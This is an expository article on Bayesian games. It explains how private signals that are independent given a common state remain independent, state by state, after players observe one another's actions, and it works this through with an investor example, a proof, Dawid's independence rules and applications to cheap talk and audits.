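# Conditional independence given a common state and separate belief updating in games

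## What does it mean for private information to be independent given a common state?

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several decision-makers, called players, choose actions, and what each player gains depends on everyone's choices. The players usually know different things. A poker player sees only her own cards, and a firm bidding for a contract knows its own costs but has to guess its rivals'. Each player therefore needs beliefs about what the others know and has to revise them as the others act.

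A player can think about each rival separately if the players' private information is unrelated, but may have to weigh every combination of things the rivals might know if it is related. Conditional independence given a common state is an intermediate case, common in economics, in which the pieces of information are related only because they all depend on one shared fact. Suppose several oil companies each run a test on the same tract of land. Their results tend to agree because they all depend on how much oil is there. But someone who already knew that amount would learn nothing about one company's result from another's. This property matters because, under conditions that need some care, it still holds after the players have watched one another act, so an observer can continue to keep one belief per player for each possible state.

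### Private variables, strategies and beliefs

A player's choice depends on what it expects of the others, on what it expects them to expect, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the theory's slow progress until then. He proposed imagining a lottery before the game, in which chance draws a "type" for each player from a probability distribution that every player knows. Each player then sees only its own type, and beliefs of every order follow from this distribution. A type can contain anything that matters to the game and that the others may not know, such as production costs, financial resources, or how much the player has found out about its rivals. A more neutral name for a player's type is its private variable, written θ_i for player i.

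MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes chapter *Static Games with Incomplete Information* begins with a firm considering whether to hire a worker. The worker knows whether his ability is high or low, so his private variable has two possible values. The firm has no private information, so its private variable has only one possible value. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for each value of a player's private variable. For example, the worker's strategy could be "work if my ability is high, shirk if it is low".

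In games with several rounds, a player's rule can also depend on what has happened so far. The public history, h, is everything that all players have observed, chiefly past actions. Player i's rule, or strategy, σ_i, gives the probability of each action for each value of θ_i and each h. Analysts usually assume that players know one another's rules but not one another's private variables, so players can learn about those variables from actions. For example, a firm that knows its worker's rule and sees him shirk can infer something about his ability.

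Bayes' rule is the arithmetic of working backwards. For two events A and B, where B has positive probability,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

The bar means "given". The left side is the probability someone assigns to A after learning B, and P(A), the prior probability, is what they assigned to it before.

### Independence with and without a condition

The private variables of n players are independent if, for every combination of values,

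P(θ_1, ..., θ_n) = P(θ_1) × ... × P(θ_n).

A player who learns its own private variable then learns nothing about anyone else's. When the equation fails, a player's own type is evidence about the others' types. In an example from the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, two players each have two possible types. Three of the four combinations have probability 1/3, and the fourth cannot occur. One of player 1's types appears in two of the possible combinations, so player 1 with that type thinks both opponent types are equally likely. The other type appears in only one, so player 1 with that type knows the opponent's type.

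With three or more players, checking the equation for each pair is not enough. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows this with two tosses of a fair coin and the events "the first toss is heads", "the second toss is heads" and "the tosses agree". Any two of these events are independent, but all three happen together with probability 1/4, not the 1/8 obtained by multiplying their separate probabilities.

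Now add a common state S, a variable on which all the private variables depend. They are conditionally independent given S if, for each value s that S can take,

P(θ_1, ..., θ_n | S = s) = P(θ_1 | S = s) × ... × P(θ_n | S = s).

Independence given a common state does not imply plain independence, nor does plain independence imply it. The textbook section *Conditional Independence* has an example for each direction. In one, a box contains an ordinary coin and a coin with two heads, and someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are independent given the coin, but not for a person who does not know which coin it is, because a first head makes the two-headed coin more likely, and therefore a second head too. For that person, each toss comes up heads with probability 3/4, so independence would give two heads a probability of 9/16, but the actual probability is 5/8.

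Extra information can also make independent events dependent. Let A be the event that a fair die shows 1 or 2, and B the event that it shows an even number. These have probabilities 1/3 and 1/2, and both occur (the roll is a 2) with probability 1/6, so they are independent. Now suppose someone reveals that the roll was a 1 or a 4. Each event then has probability 1/2, but they cannot both occur, so they are dependent given this information.

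### Three investors

Three players each decide whether to invest in the same project. The state S is good or bad, with probability 1/2 each. Each player's private variable is a signal about S, high or low, that only that player sees. A signal is high with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad state, and the three signals are independent given the state. A player invests with probability 0.9 after a high signal and 0.3 after a low one.

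The signals follow the pattern of the simplest model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how people learn from one another's choices. In that model, too, the two states are equally likely, nobody observes the state, the signals are independent given the state, and people see what their predecessors did but not why. People in that model choose whichever action is more likely to be right, whereas the investment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are assumed here, not calculated from payoffs.

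Take two of the investors. Averaged over the two states, each has a high signal with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the signals were independent, both would be high with probability 0.25. In fact,

P(both high) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34.

| Signals of players 1 and 2 | Good state | Bad state | State unknown | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
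| high, low | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| low, high | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| low, low | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Every entry in either state's column is the product of two separate probabilities. For example, 0.64 is 0.8 × 0.8, and 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. The "state unknown" column is the average of the two state columns, and an average of products is generally not itself a product. All of the dependence between the signals comes from this averaging. The gap is wider with three players, whose signals are all high with probability 0.26, about twice the 0.125 that independence would give.

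Bayes' rule shows the same dependence from a single investor's point of view. A high signal raises the probability of the good state from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. The probability that another investor also has a high signal then rises from 0.5 to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. If the investor had known from the start that the state was good, the probability that the other investor had a high signal would have been 0.8 both before and after the first investor's signal arrived.

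The players' actions are also dependent, but less so than their signals. A player invests with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 in the good state and 0.42 in the bad one, or 0.6 overall. Two players both invest with probability 0.3924, compared with 0.36 if their actions were independent. This excess is about a third of the excess for signals, because players with low signals sometimes invest and players with high signals sometimes stay out.

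### The same structure as a graph

In a diagram of the example, an arrow from one variable to another means that the probabilities of the second depend directly on the first. Arrows run from the state to each of the three players' signals, and from each signal to that player's action. There are no other arrows, so the state affects an action only through that player's signal, and any path between two players' signals passes through the state. In a game where players move in turn and respond to what they have seen, the diagram would also need arrows from earlier actions to later ones.

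Philosophers know the upper half of this diagram from Hans Reichenbach's work. He held that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that "screens off" one from the other, meaning that the correlation disappears given the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives probabilities for his example of a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat together. The food is bad with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is not. Both fall ill with probability 0.073, where independence would give 0.0289. The calculation is the same one that gave 0.34 for the investors. Whether every correlation in nature has such an explanation is disputed. Someone modelling a game doesn't need to settle this, because the model assumes screening off when it specifies how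 chance assigns the private variables.

Conditional independence can be a bad assumption, usually because S leaves something out. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if two events have two separate common causes, neither cause alone may screen them off. Suppose the three investors had all read the same analyst's report, with its own errors, before forming a view. Their signals would then agree more often than conditional independence implies, even among projects that are all good. Letting S stand for both the quality of the project and the content of the report fixes this. Combining values of S causes a similar problem. If projects could be good, fair or bad, "not good" would usually be too coarse a state, because among projects that are not good, a high signal for one investor makes "fair" more likely, and so makes high signals for the others more likely.

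Gossner, Kalai and Weber observe in *Information Independence and Common Knowledge* that players' types are always conditionally independent given a variable that reveals everything. If S is the complete list of private variables, nothing random remains once S is given, so the product formula holds trivially. The claim that private variables are independent given some state is therefore always true. It becomes useful when S is much simpler than the private variables it accounts for.

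S does not have to be unique either. In another of their examples, two players each receive a number from 1 to 3, and all pairs are equally likely except (1, 1), which never occurs. The numbers are dependent, but knowing whether the first number is 1 makes them independent, and so does knowing whether the second number is 1. Neither piece of information always determines the other.

### Who knows the state

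Conditional independence given S depends only on the probabilities, not on what the players know about S. However, their knowledge of S affects how they can use the independence.

The easiest case is a state that is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This requires more than everyone knowing the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes students who each arrive for class knowing that the instructor will be late, but it doesn't follow that any of them knows that the others know. Gossner and colleagues use the weather as an example of a state that is common knowledge. Two players both see whether it is sunny or rainy, and each privately learns whether he is happy or depressed. Their moods are independent given the weather, so the players can treat a sunny day and a rainy day as two separate games,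 each with independent private variables.

Sometimes only some of the players know the state. In one of the MIT OpenCourseWare exercises, the payoffs depend on a number that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only player 2 knows which. This needs no new concept, because the state can be included in the private variable of any player who knows it. Harsanyi treated shared knowledge in the same way. If two players both know a parameter that others do not, each player's type includes a copy of it, and the two copies are always equal. The types are then strongly dependent, but the product formula still holds because each copy is constant given S = s. If investor 1 were an insider who knew the project's quality, her private variable would be the pair (signal, state). In the good state, it would be (high, good) with probability 0.8 and (low, good) with probability 0.2, still independently of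 the other two signals.

The remaining case is a state that no player knows. *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020) studies such a game over many rounds. Each player keeps receiving private, noisy observations of a hidden state, and everyone sees all the actions. The observations in each round are independent across players given the state and the previous actions. A player has to estimate both the state and the other players' private variables, and these estimates depend on each other. Harsanyi removed parameters that nobody knows by averaging over them, which leaves a game described by types alone. In the investor example, this would mean dropping the table's two state columns and keeping the averaged one. The probabilities would be correct but would lose their product form, which is a reason to keep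 S in the description even though no player sees it.

People may be able to infer a state that none of them observes directly. Gossner and colleagues imagine three people whose moods depend on the ozone level, which none of them can measure. Each mood is 2 or 4 when ozone is low, and −1 or 1 when it is high. Anyone with a mood of 4 can tell that the others' moods are also 2 or 4, and everyone can reason in the same way about everyone else, so the ozone level is in effect common knowledge. The investors cannot infer the state with certainty, because both signals occur in both states. A high signal takes an investor's belief in the good state to 0.8, and a low signal takes it to 0.2.

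## Why does one player's action leave the beliefs about the others unchanged once the state is fixed?

If investor 1 decides first and everyone sees her invest, an observer who already knows that the project is good becomes more confident that her signal was high, because investors with high signals invest more often. The observer learns nothing about investor 2's signal, because investor 1's choice depended only on her own signal and some randomness of her own, and both are independent of investor 2's signal given the project's quality. An observer who did not know the project's quality would also revise the belief about investor 2's signal, but only because the investment is evidence about the project.

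The same reasoning works for any number of players and rounds, even when players react to one another.

### The theorem and its conditions

The result needs five conditions:

1. For each value s of the state, the private variables are independent given S = s. They and the state stay the same throughout the game.
2. In each round, player i takes action a_i with probability σ_i(a_i | θ_i, h). Players who act in the same round randomise independently of one another.
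3. Everyone sees every action, and the public history contains nothing else that depends on the private variables.
4. Everyone knows the strategies.
5. The actions that the players take had positive probability beforehand.

Then after every public history h, and for every state s that is still possible,

P(θ_1, ..., θ_n | s, h) = b_1(θ_1 | s, h) × ... × b_n(θ_n | s, h).

The per-player belief b_i(θ_i | s, h) is the probability of θ_i for someone who knows the state s and has seen the public history h. When player i acts, only b_i changes.

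Condition 3 is easy to break by accident, because payoffs are observations too. If a player's payoff depends on everyone's private variables, anyone who sees it can infer something about those variables. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, therefore assume that players do not see their payoffs until the game ends. They note that each player's payoff could instead depend only on the actions and that player's own private variable, so that the player would learn nothing new from seeing it.

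Condition 4 affects the values of the beliefs but not the independence. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos note that the product formula holds whatever strategies the players use. Someone who has the wrong idea of investor 1's strategy will draw the wrong conclusion about her signal. Given the state, this mistake doesn't affect the beliefs about the other investors. If the state is unknown, the mistake also distorts the belief about the project, which in turn distorts the beliefs about the other investors.

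Condition 5 covers two situations. If an action is impossible in one state but possible in another, observing it rules out the first state, so per-player beliefs for that state are no longer needed. If the action is impossible in every state, Bayes' rule can't determine the beliefs, and they must be specified another way.

### The proof

The proof goes round by round. Before anyone has acted, the formula is just condition 1. Suppose it holds after some history h, and the players then take actions a = (a_1, ..., a_n). A player who does not move in this round counts as taking the only available action with probability 1. By condition 2,

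P(a | θ_1, ..., θ_n, s, h) = σ_1(a_1 | θ_1, h) × ... × σ_n(a_n | θ_n, h).

The state does not appear on the right. A player who doesn't know it cannot act on it, and for a player who does know it, it is part of θ_i. Bayes' rule now multiplies the old joint belief by this probability and divides by the total probability of a in state s. The numerator is

b_1(θ_1 | s, h) σ_1(a_1 | θ_1, h) × ... × b_n(θ_n | s, h) σ_n(a_n | θ_n, h),

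and the denominator is the sum of this expression over all combinations of private variables. Each factor involves only one player's variable, so the sum of products equals a product of sums, just as x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1 + x_2)(y_1 + y_2). Define

L_i(s) = Σ b_i(θ_i | s, h) σ_i(a_i | θ_i, h),

where the sum runs over the values of θ_i. The denominator is then L_1(s) × ... × L_n(s), and dividing factor by factor gives

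P(θ_1, ..., θ_n | s, h, a) = [b_1 σ_1 / L_1(s)] × ... × [b_n σ_n / L_n(s)].

Each bracket is a probability distribution over one player's private variable, so the joint belief is again a product. By induction, it is a product after every history. For a player who did not move, σ_i = 1 and L_i(s) = 1, so the bracket equals the old belief.

The proof can also cover all rounds at once. Given the state, the probability of θ_i after a long history is proportional to its starting probability times the product of σ_i(a_i | θ_i, h) over all rounds so far, where a_i and h are the action and history for each round. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos prove their version this way, for players who receive a new private observation in every round. Vasal and colleagues give both a direct proof and a proof by induction for a game whose private variables are independent from the start and so need no common state.

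### Updating in two layers

The proof also contains the recipe for updating. After each round an observer revises the per-player beliefs, separately for each possible state:

new b_i(θ_i | s) = b_i(θ_i | s) × σ_i(a_i | θ_i, h) / L_i(s).

The observer then revises the state belief:

new P(s) = P(s) × L_1(s) × ... × L_n(s) / (the sum of the same expression over all states).

L_i(s), which connects the two layers, is the probability that someone who knew the state and the history would have assigned to player i's action before seeing it. An action that is more likely in one state than in another changes the belief about the state, even if the player's only information about the state is one noisy signal.

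The state belief does not appear in the first formula, so two observers who start with different opinions of the project can agree on how to read investor 1's action in each state. If one started with a probability of 0.2 that the project was good and the other with 0.5, they would still hold identical per-player beliefs after any history.

Players can still take one another into account when they choose, even though the beliefs about them update separately. Vasal and colleagues compute equilibria of a game in which two players decide each round whether to pay for something that benefits both. Each player's cost is private and either low or high. When future rewards matter enough, a low-cost player sometimes refuses to pay, to pass for a high-cost player and leave the expense to the other. Whether it does so depends on the public beliefs about both players. The belief about player 2 can therefore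 affect σ_1 and what an observer infers from player 1's action, but that inference concerns only player 1's cost.

Suppose everyone sees a public report y whose probability, P(y | s), depends on the state but not on the private variables. This probability is the same for every value of θ_i, so it cancels when we update the belief about θ_i given s. Only the belief about the state changes, with each state reweighted in proportion to P(y | s). A report by an analyst who had talked to investor 1 would not qualify, because it could also depend on that investor's private variable.

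### The investors after one of them invests

Suppose that investor 1 alone has acted, and she invested. L_1(good) and L_1(bad) are the probabilities of investing found earlier, 0.78 and 0.42. Since a high signal leads to investment with probability 0.9, the belief that her signal is high becomes 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.78 = 0.923 in the good state and 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.42 = 0.429 in the bad state. The probability of the good state becomes

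0.5 × 0.78 / (0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.42) = 0.65.

The probability that investor 2's signal is high is still 0.8 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad. The weight on each state has changed, so the overall probability that his signal is high rises from 0.5 to 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59. The corresponding overall probability for investor 1 is 0.75.

These are the beliefs of a public observer, who sees the action but no signal. They give the following joint probabilities.

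| Signals of investors 1 and 2 | Good state | Bad state | State unknown | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 0.738 | 0.086 | 0.51 | 0.4425 |
| high, low | 0.185 | 0.343 | 0.24 | 0.3075 |
| low, high | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.08 | 0.1475 |
| low, low | 0.015 | 0.457 | 0.17 | 0.1025 |

Within each state, each entry is the product of the two signals' separate probabilities; for example, 0.738 is 0.923 × 0.8. When the state is unknown, both signals are high with probability 0.51, but multiplying their average probabilities, 0.75 and 0.59, gives 0.4425. The signals are independent only given the state, so an observer who kept only the two averages would get the joint probabilities wrong.

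With two states, the gap between the true probability and the product is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good state, times the difference between the two states in the belief about investor 1, times the same difference for investor 2. Here that is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.494 × 0.6 = 0.0675. Before anyone acted, it was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The gap goes to zero as the observer becomes sure of the state. It is also zero if one investor's actions reveal her signal completely, because the belief about her is then the same in both states.

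Suppose a newspaper reports that the project is good, which happens with probability 0.7 if the project is good and 0.3 if it is bad, independently of the signals and actions given the state. The probability of the good state rises from 0.65 to 0.455 / 0.56 = 0.8125. The beliefs about each investor given the state do not change. They remain 0.923 and 0.429 for investor 1 and 0.8 and 0.2 for investor 2. The averages across states move to 0.83 and 0.6875 because the probabilities of the states have changed.

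### Why the actions can still be related

The theorem is about the players' private variables, not their actions. If investor 2 decides after seeing investor 1's choice, he will probably take it into account. Suppose that if she invested, he invests with probability 0.95 after a high signal and 0.5 after a low one, and that if she stayed out, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. (These numbers, like the earlier ones, are assumed, not derived from payoffs.) In the good state he then invests with probability 0.86 if she did and 0.58 if she did not, so the two actions are dependent even for someone who knows that the project is good.

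The signals still remain independent given the state. If investor 2 invests after investor 1, the probability that his signal is high, given the good state, rises from 0.8 to 0.76 / 0.86 = 0.884, while the probability that hers is high stays at 0.923. His strategy σ_2(a_2 | θ_2, h) depends on her action only through the history h, which everyone has already seen. With h given, σ_2 is the same whether her signal was high or low. Given the state, he knows nothing about her signal beyond what everyone learned from her action, so an observer learns nothing more about it from his.

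In the extreme case, investor 2 copies investor 1, and investor 2's action adds no information. L_2(s) is 1 in both states, so neither layer changes. Followers in an information cascade also add no information, because they imitate their predecessors whatever their own signals are.

The argument depends on the observer having seen investor 1's action. Someone who knew that the project was good but saw only investor 2's decision to invest would have to guess what he was reacting to. With the numbers above, investor 2's action would raise the probability that investor 1's signal was high from 0.8 to 0.834.

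### The same result from general rules

The proof above used sums over finitely many values. A second derivation uses no sums at all, only rules for reasoning about conditional independence. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, argued that a few simple properties of conditional independence provide a framework for much of statistical inference. Writing X ⊥ Y | Z for "X is independent of Y given Z", the four that matter here are:

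- Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z.
- Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (W, Z).
- Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Y, Z), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z.

Decomposition means that if Y and W together are uninformative about X, so is Y alone. Weak union means that learning part of some irrelevant information does not make the rest relevant. Contraction means that if Y is uninformative about X, and W adds no information about X once Y is known, then Y and W together are uninformative about X.

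Suppose player i takes action A_i after history h, and let j be any other player. Write θ_−j for the private variables of everyone except j, which include θ_i. The derivation starts from two facts:

θ_j ⊥ θ_−j | (S, h),

θ_j ⊥ A_i | (θ_−j, S, h).

The first is the independence that held before the action. The second follows from condition 2, since A_i depends only on θ_i, h and player i's own randomness. Contraction combines them into

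θ_j ⊥ (θ_−j, A_i) | (S, h).

Decomposition then gives θ_j ⊥ A_i | (S, h), so player i's action provides no evidence about player j once the state is given. Weak union gives θ_j ⊥ θ_−j | (A_i, S, h), so θ_j remains independent of the other players' θs after the action. Because this holds for every player j other than i, one can split off those players one at a time until only i remains, which shows that the joint belief given the state is still a product of beliefs about each player. Simultaneous actions can be processed one at a time in any order, since independent randomisation means that a later action in the list does not depend on an earlier one.

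This derivation has practical advantages over the first. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) proves these rules for random variables in general, so the private variables can be costs or valuations on a continuous scale. The textbook section *Conditional Independence* lists a fifth rule, intersection, which together with the four above makes up the graphoid axioms. Intersection derives X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z from X ⊥ W | (Y, Z) and X ⊥ Y | (W, Z), but in general it requires every combination of values to have positive probability. For example, if X, Y and W are all copies of one coin toss, both premises hold but the conclusion is false. Zero probabilities are common because strategies often never take some action after some signal, so it helps that the derivation does not use intersection.

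The state doesn't need a probability. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, explains that the rules remain valid when some of the variables are not random, provided that the starting assumptions and the conclusion only condition on those variables. S meets that requirement here, so an observer who assigns no probability to the project being good can still keep separate beliefs about each player for each state, and needs a prior only for the second layer of the update.

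Dawid also describes how to check such claims on a graph. He keeps only the variables in question and everything upstream of them, draws a line between any two that both have arrows into a third, and then drops the arrowheads. If every path between two variables now passes through something the observer knows, the two are independent given that knowledge.

For two investors who move in turn, the earlier diagram gains an arrow from action 1 to action 2. Signal 2 and action 1 now both point to action 2, so the procedure joins them. Every path from signal 1 to signal 2 then goes through the state or action 1, and an observer who knows both the state and action 1 has blocked all the paths. For an observer who saw only investor 2, the path from signal 1 through action 1 to signal 2 is open. The two actions are also joined by a direct line, which knowing the state cannot block.

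### Which observations preserve the product

The proof needed only a probability that splits into one factor per player. Any observation with such a probability, not just an action, keeps the private variables independent, and the condition is also necessary.

Fix a state s, and suppose the private variables are independent given s, with probabilities p_i(θ_i) that are all positive. Let ℓ(θ_1, ..., θ_n) be the probability of some public observation for each combination of private variables, and suppose the observation has positive probability overall. Then the private variables are independent given s and the observation exactly when

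ℓ(θ_1, ..., θ_n) = f_1(θ_1) × ... × f_n(θ_n)

for some functions f_1, ..., f_n and all combinations of values.

In one direction the proof is the induction step again, with f_i in place of σ_i. *Conditional Independence* has the same calculation for statistical parameters: independent priors and a likelihood that splits give independent posteriors, and a statistician can analyse each part using only some of the data. For the other direction, suppose the posterior is a product of distributions q_i(θ_i). Bayes' rule says that

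q_1(θ_1) × ... × q_n(θ_n) = p_1(θ_1) × ... × p_n(θ_n) × ℓ(θ_1, ..., θ_n) / L,

where L is the overall probability of the observation in state s. None of the p_i is zero, so we can divide by them:

ℓ(θ_1, ..., θ_n) = L × [q_1(θ_1) / p_1(θ_1)] × ... × [q_n(θ_n) / p_n(θ_n)].

This has the required form once the constant L is absorbed into any one of the factors. Assuming positive probabilities is a mild restriction, because if a private variable has a value with probability zero in state s, we can delete that value and apply the result to the rest. When the state is unknown, we apply the test to each possible state separately, and the factors can differ between states.

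With two players and two signals each, the likelihood has product form exactly when ℓ(high, high) × ℓ(low, low) = ℓ(high, low) × ℓ(low, high). When investor 1 invests, both sides equal 0.9 × 0.3, because investor 2's signal does not affect the likelihood.

The words "all combinations of values" are essential. *Conditional Independence* illustrates this with two independent waiting times X and W, both exponentially distributed with rate λ. Let Y = X + W. The joint density of X and Y is λ²e^(−λy) when y > x > 0 and zero otherwise. X and Y are dependent, since X can never be larger than Y. This dependence comes entirely from the restriction on the range, because the expression λ²e^(−λy) is itself a product of a constant and a function of y.

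As a special case, suppose the public learns only that the private variables lie in some set of combinations. The likelihood is then 1 inside the set and 0 outside. It has product form exactly when the set consists of a separate condition on each player, such as "θ_1 is in A_1 and θ_2 is in A_2". This is because a product is non-zero exactly where every factor is non-zero, which is a separate condition on each player. Learning that investor 1's signal is high has this form, with no restriction on investor 2. Learning that the two signals agree links them even if the project's quality is known, because agreement can't be split into a separate condition on each signal.

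Strategies without randomisation always lead to this case, because each action then reveals a set of private variables that would have produced it. *Who Says What* (Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contains an example where these actions are public messages. Each player has a private number, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The sum of these numbers is called the state of the world in the paper, but it depends on the private variables and not the other way round, so it does not play the role of S, and here no S is needed. After sending their messages, players each choose a later action, which they want to be close to the sum plus a personal bias and close to the other players' later actions.

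Players with different biases have reasons to exaggerate, so their messages can only be coarse. In equilibrium, each player divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports which one contains its number. For two players whose biases differ by 0.1, the formula from Bhowmik and colleagues allows at most three intervals. The player with the higher bias can report "0 to 0.067", "0.067 to 0.4" or "0.4 to 1". The other player's intervals have the same lengths in reverse order, starting with "0 to 0.6". An outsider who hears "0.4 to 1" from the first player and "0 to 0.6" from the second believes that the pair of numbers is equally likely to be anywhere in the corresponding rectangle. The two numbers are therefore still independent, and Bhowmik and colleagues use this independence to work out what each player expects the others to do.

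When messages are private and players can send them only to their neighbours in a network, a player revises its belief about each neighbour from that neighbour's message alone and keeps its original beliefs about everyone else. It learns nothing about the others from its own messages, including those that deviate from equilibrium.

### Audits that nobody sees in full

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) relies on the product form in a setting where the players do not see each other's actions. It models a firm and an inspector over many periods. The firm either always complies with a rule or chooses each period whether to violate it. The inspector either has limited capacity and audits with a fixed low probability, or can raise that probability through more effort. Each knows its own type, and the two types are independent at the start. An audit of a violating firm detects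 the violation with probability d, and detection ends the relationship.

While the relationship lasts, each period ends with either no audit or a clean audit, meaning one that finds nothing. Let v be 1 if the firm violates and 0 if it complies, and let t be the probability of an audit given the inspector's type and effort. Then

P(no audit) = 1 × (1 − t),

P(clean audit) = (1 − dv) × t.

In both lines the first factor depends only on the firm and the second only on the inspector. Lukyanov's product lemma follows by induction. After any sequence of missed and clean audits, the two types are independent, whatever the strategies. Each player also remembers its own hidden past actions and may act on them, so the lemma combines a player's type and past actions into one private variable. These variables are also independent after any such sequence, so neither player can learn anything about the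 other from its own past actions.

Suppose each type of firm and each type of inspector has probability 0.5. The firm violates whenever it has a choice, d is 0.5, and the audit probability is 0.2 for the constrained inspector and 0.6 for the other. A period without an audit raises the probability of a constrained inspector to 0.667 and leaves the belief about the firm at 0.5. A clean audit changes both beliefs, but separately. The probability of a constrained inspector falls to 0.25, and the probability of a firm that always complies rises to 0.667.

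The lemma requires both sides to observe whether an audit took place, even if it found nothing. Someone who knows only that the firm has not been caught cannot tell whether there was no audit or an audit that found nothing. The probability of that observation is 1 − dvt, which does not factor into a separate term for each player. In the example, a period in which the firm is not caught leaves the probability that the inspector is constrained at 0.5 if the firm always complies, but raises it to 0.5625 if the firm violates.

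Lukyanov mentions two further changes that would put the result in doubt. If the inspector could see the losses from an undetected violation, those losses would reveal the firm's conduct. If effort made audits more accurate instead of more frequent, the probability of a clean audit would generally depend jointly on the firm's conduct and the inspector's effort. The lemma would then need a new argument.

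## What does each player believe about the others when the state is unknown?

The public belief is the belief of someone who has seen only the actions. A player also knows its own private variable, and when the state is unknown, that variable is evidence about the other players.

### From the public belief to a player's own

Player i can compute its private belief from the public one in two steps. It first revises the state belief, using its own private variable as evidence:

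P(s | θ_i, h) = P(s | h) × b_i(θ_i | s, h) / (the sum of the same expression over all states).

It then averages the other players' per-player beliefs over the states, with these new probabilities as weights:

P(θ_−i | θ_i, h) = Σ P(s | θ_i, h) × (the product of b_j(θ_j | s, h) over all players j except i).

The sum is over the states. The per-player beliefs b_j are the public ones, because θ_i gives no information about the other players once the state is known. Two players who have seen the same history can therefore disagree about a third only if they disagree about the state.

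Suppose again that investor 1 has invested and the other two have not yet decided. The public probability of a good project is 0.65. If investor 3 has a high signal, he raises this to

0.65 × 0.8 / (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) = 0.52 / 0.59 = 0.881.

If investor 1's signal is high, he believes the project is good with probability 0.881, so he believes investor 2's signal is high with probability 0.881 × 0.8 + 0.119 × 0.2 = 0.729. If his own signal is low, the probability of a good project falls to 0.13 / 0.41 = 0.317, and the probability that investor 2's signal is high falls to 0.390.

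| Probability that | Public observer | Investor 3, high signal | Investor 3, low signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the project is good | 0.65 | 0.881 | 0.317 |
| investor 1's signal is high | 0.75 | 0.864 | 0.585 |
| investor 2's signal is high | 0.59 | 0.729 | 0.390 |
| both of these signals are high | 0.51 | 0.661 | 0.293 |
| both, if they were independent | 0.4425 | 0.630 | 0.228 |

Investor 3's joint probability for the other two investors' signals is not the product of his separate probabilities for each. With a high signal, he assigns probability 0.661 to both of the others having high signals, while the product is 0.630. The gap is about twice as large if his signal is low, because a low signal conflicts with investor 1's decision and leaves him less sure about the project. He therefore has to calculate the joint probability in each state and then average over the states, rather than keep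 one probability for each rival.

Investor 1's case differs slightly because the public belief already contains some of her information. If her signal is high, she gave the good state a probability of 0.8 before she invested, and she learned nothing from her own action. The formula still gives 0.8 because the public belief about her signal has also changed: 0.65 × 0.923 / (0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.429) = 0.8. If she used the original signal probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.923 and 0.429, she would count her signal twice and get 0.881.

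Bistritz, Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Do Informational Cascades Happen with Non-myopic Agents?*, correct for this double counting explicitly. In their game, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and each player has a private signal that is wrong with probability p. In each round chance picks one player, who can buy the product or wait. Strategies involve no randomisation, so an action reveals the player's signal either completely or not at all. A player's private odds that the product is good are

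public odds × ((1 − p) / p)^(x − y),

where x is the player's own signal, 1 or −1, and y is the signal that the others have inferred, or 0 if they have inferred none. With p = 0.2, the number in brackets is 4. A player with a good signal that the others don't know about multiplies the public odds by 4. Once her action has revealed it, the exponent is zero and she agrees with the public. If she bought despite a bad signal when the others expected her to follow it, they have counted a good signal that doesn't exist. She then divides the public odds by 16, once by 4 to take out the false signal and once more to put in the true one.

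### When a player can treat the others as independent

Investor 3 lacks what Gossner and colleagues call subjective independence, which means that each player, knowing its own type, regards the other players' types as independent of one another. This property is useful partly because it lets a player apply the law of large numbers. An investor with a high signal who faces a thousand others and has seen no actions gives each of them a probability of 0.68 of having a high signal. If she treated their signals as independent, she would be almost certain that about 680 of them were high. But the number will be about 800 if the project is good, which she thinks has probability 0.8, and about 200 if it is bad.

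The property also matters with few players. Gossner and colleagues cite Kalai and Lehrer's result that, in repeated games with subjectively independent types, play in every equilibrium eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows all the types.

The main theorem of Gossner and colleagues shows how restrictive subjective independence is. Suppose there are at least three players, and they agree on the probabilities with which chance draws the types. Then the types are subjectively independent exactly when they are independent conditional on some common-knowledge variable, meaning one whose value every player can work out from its own type.

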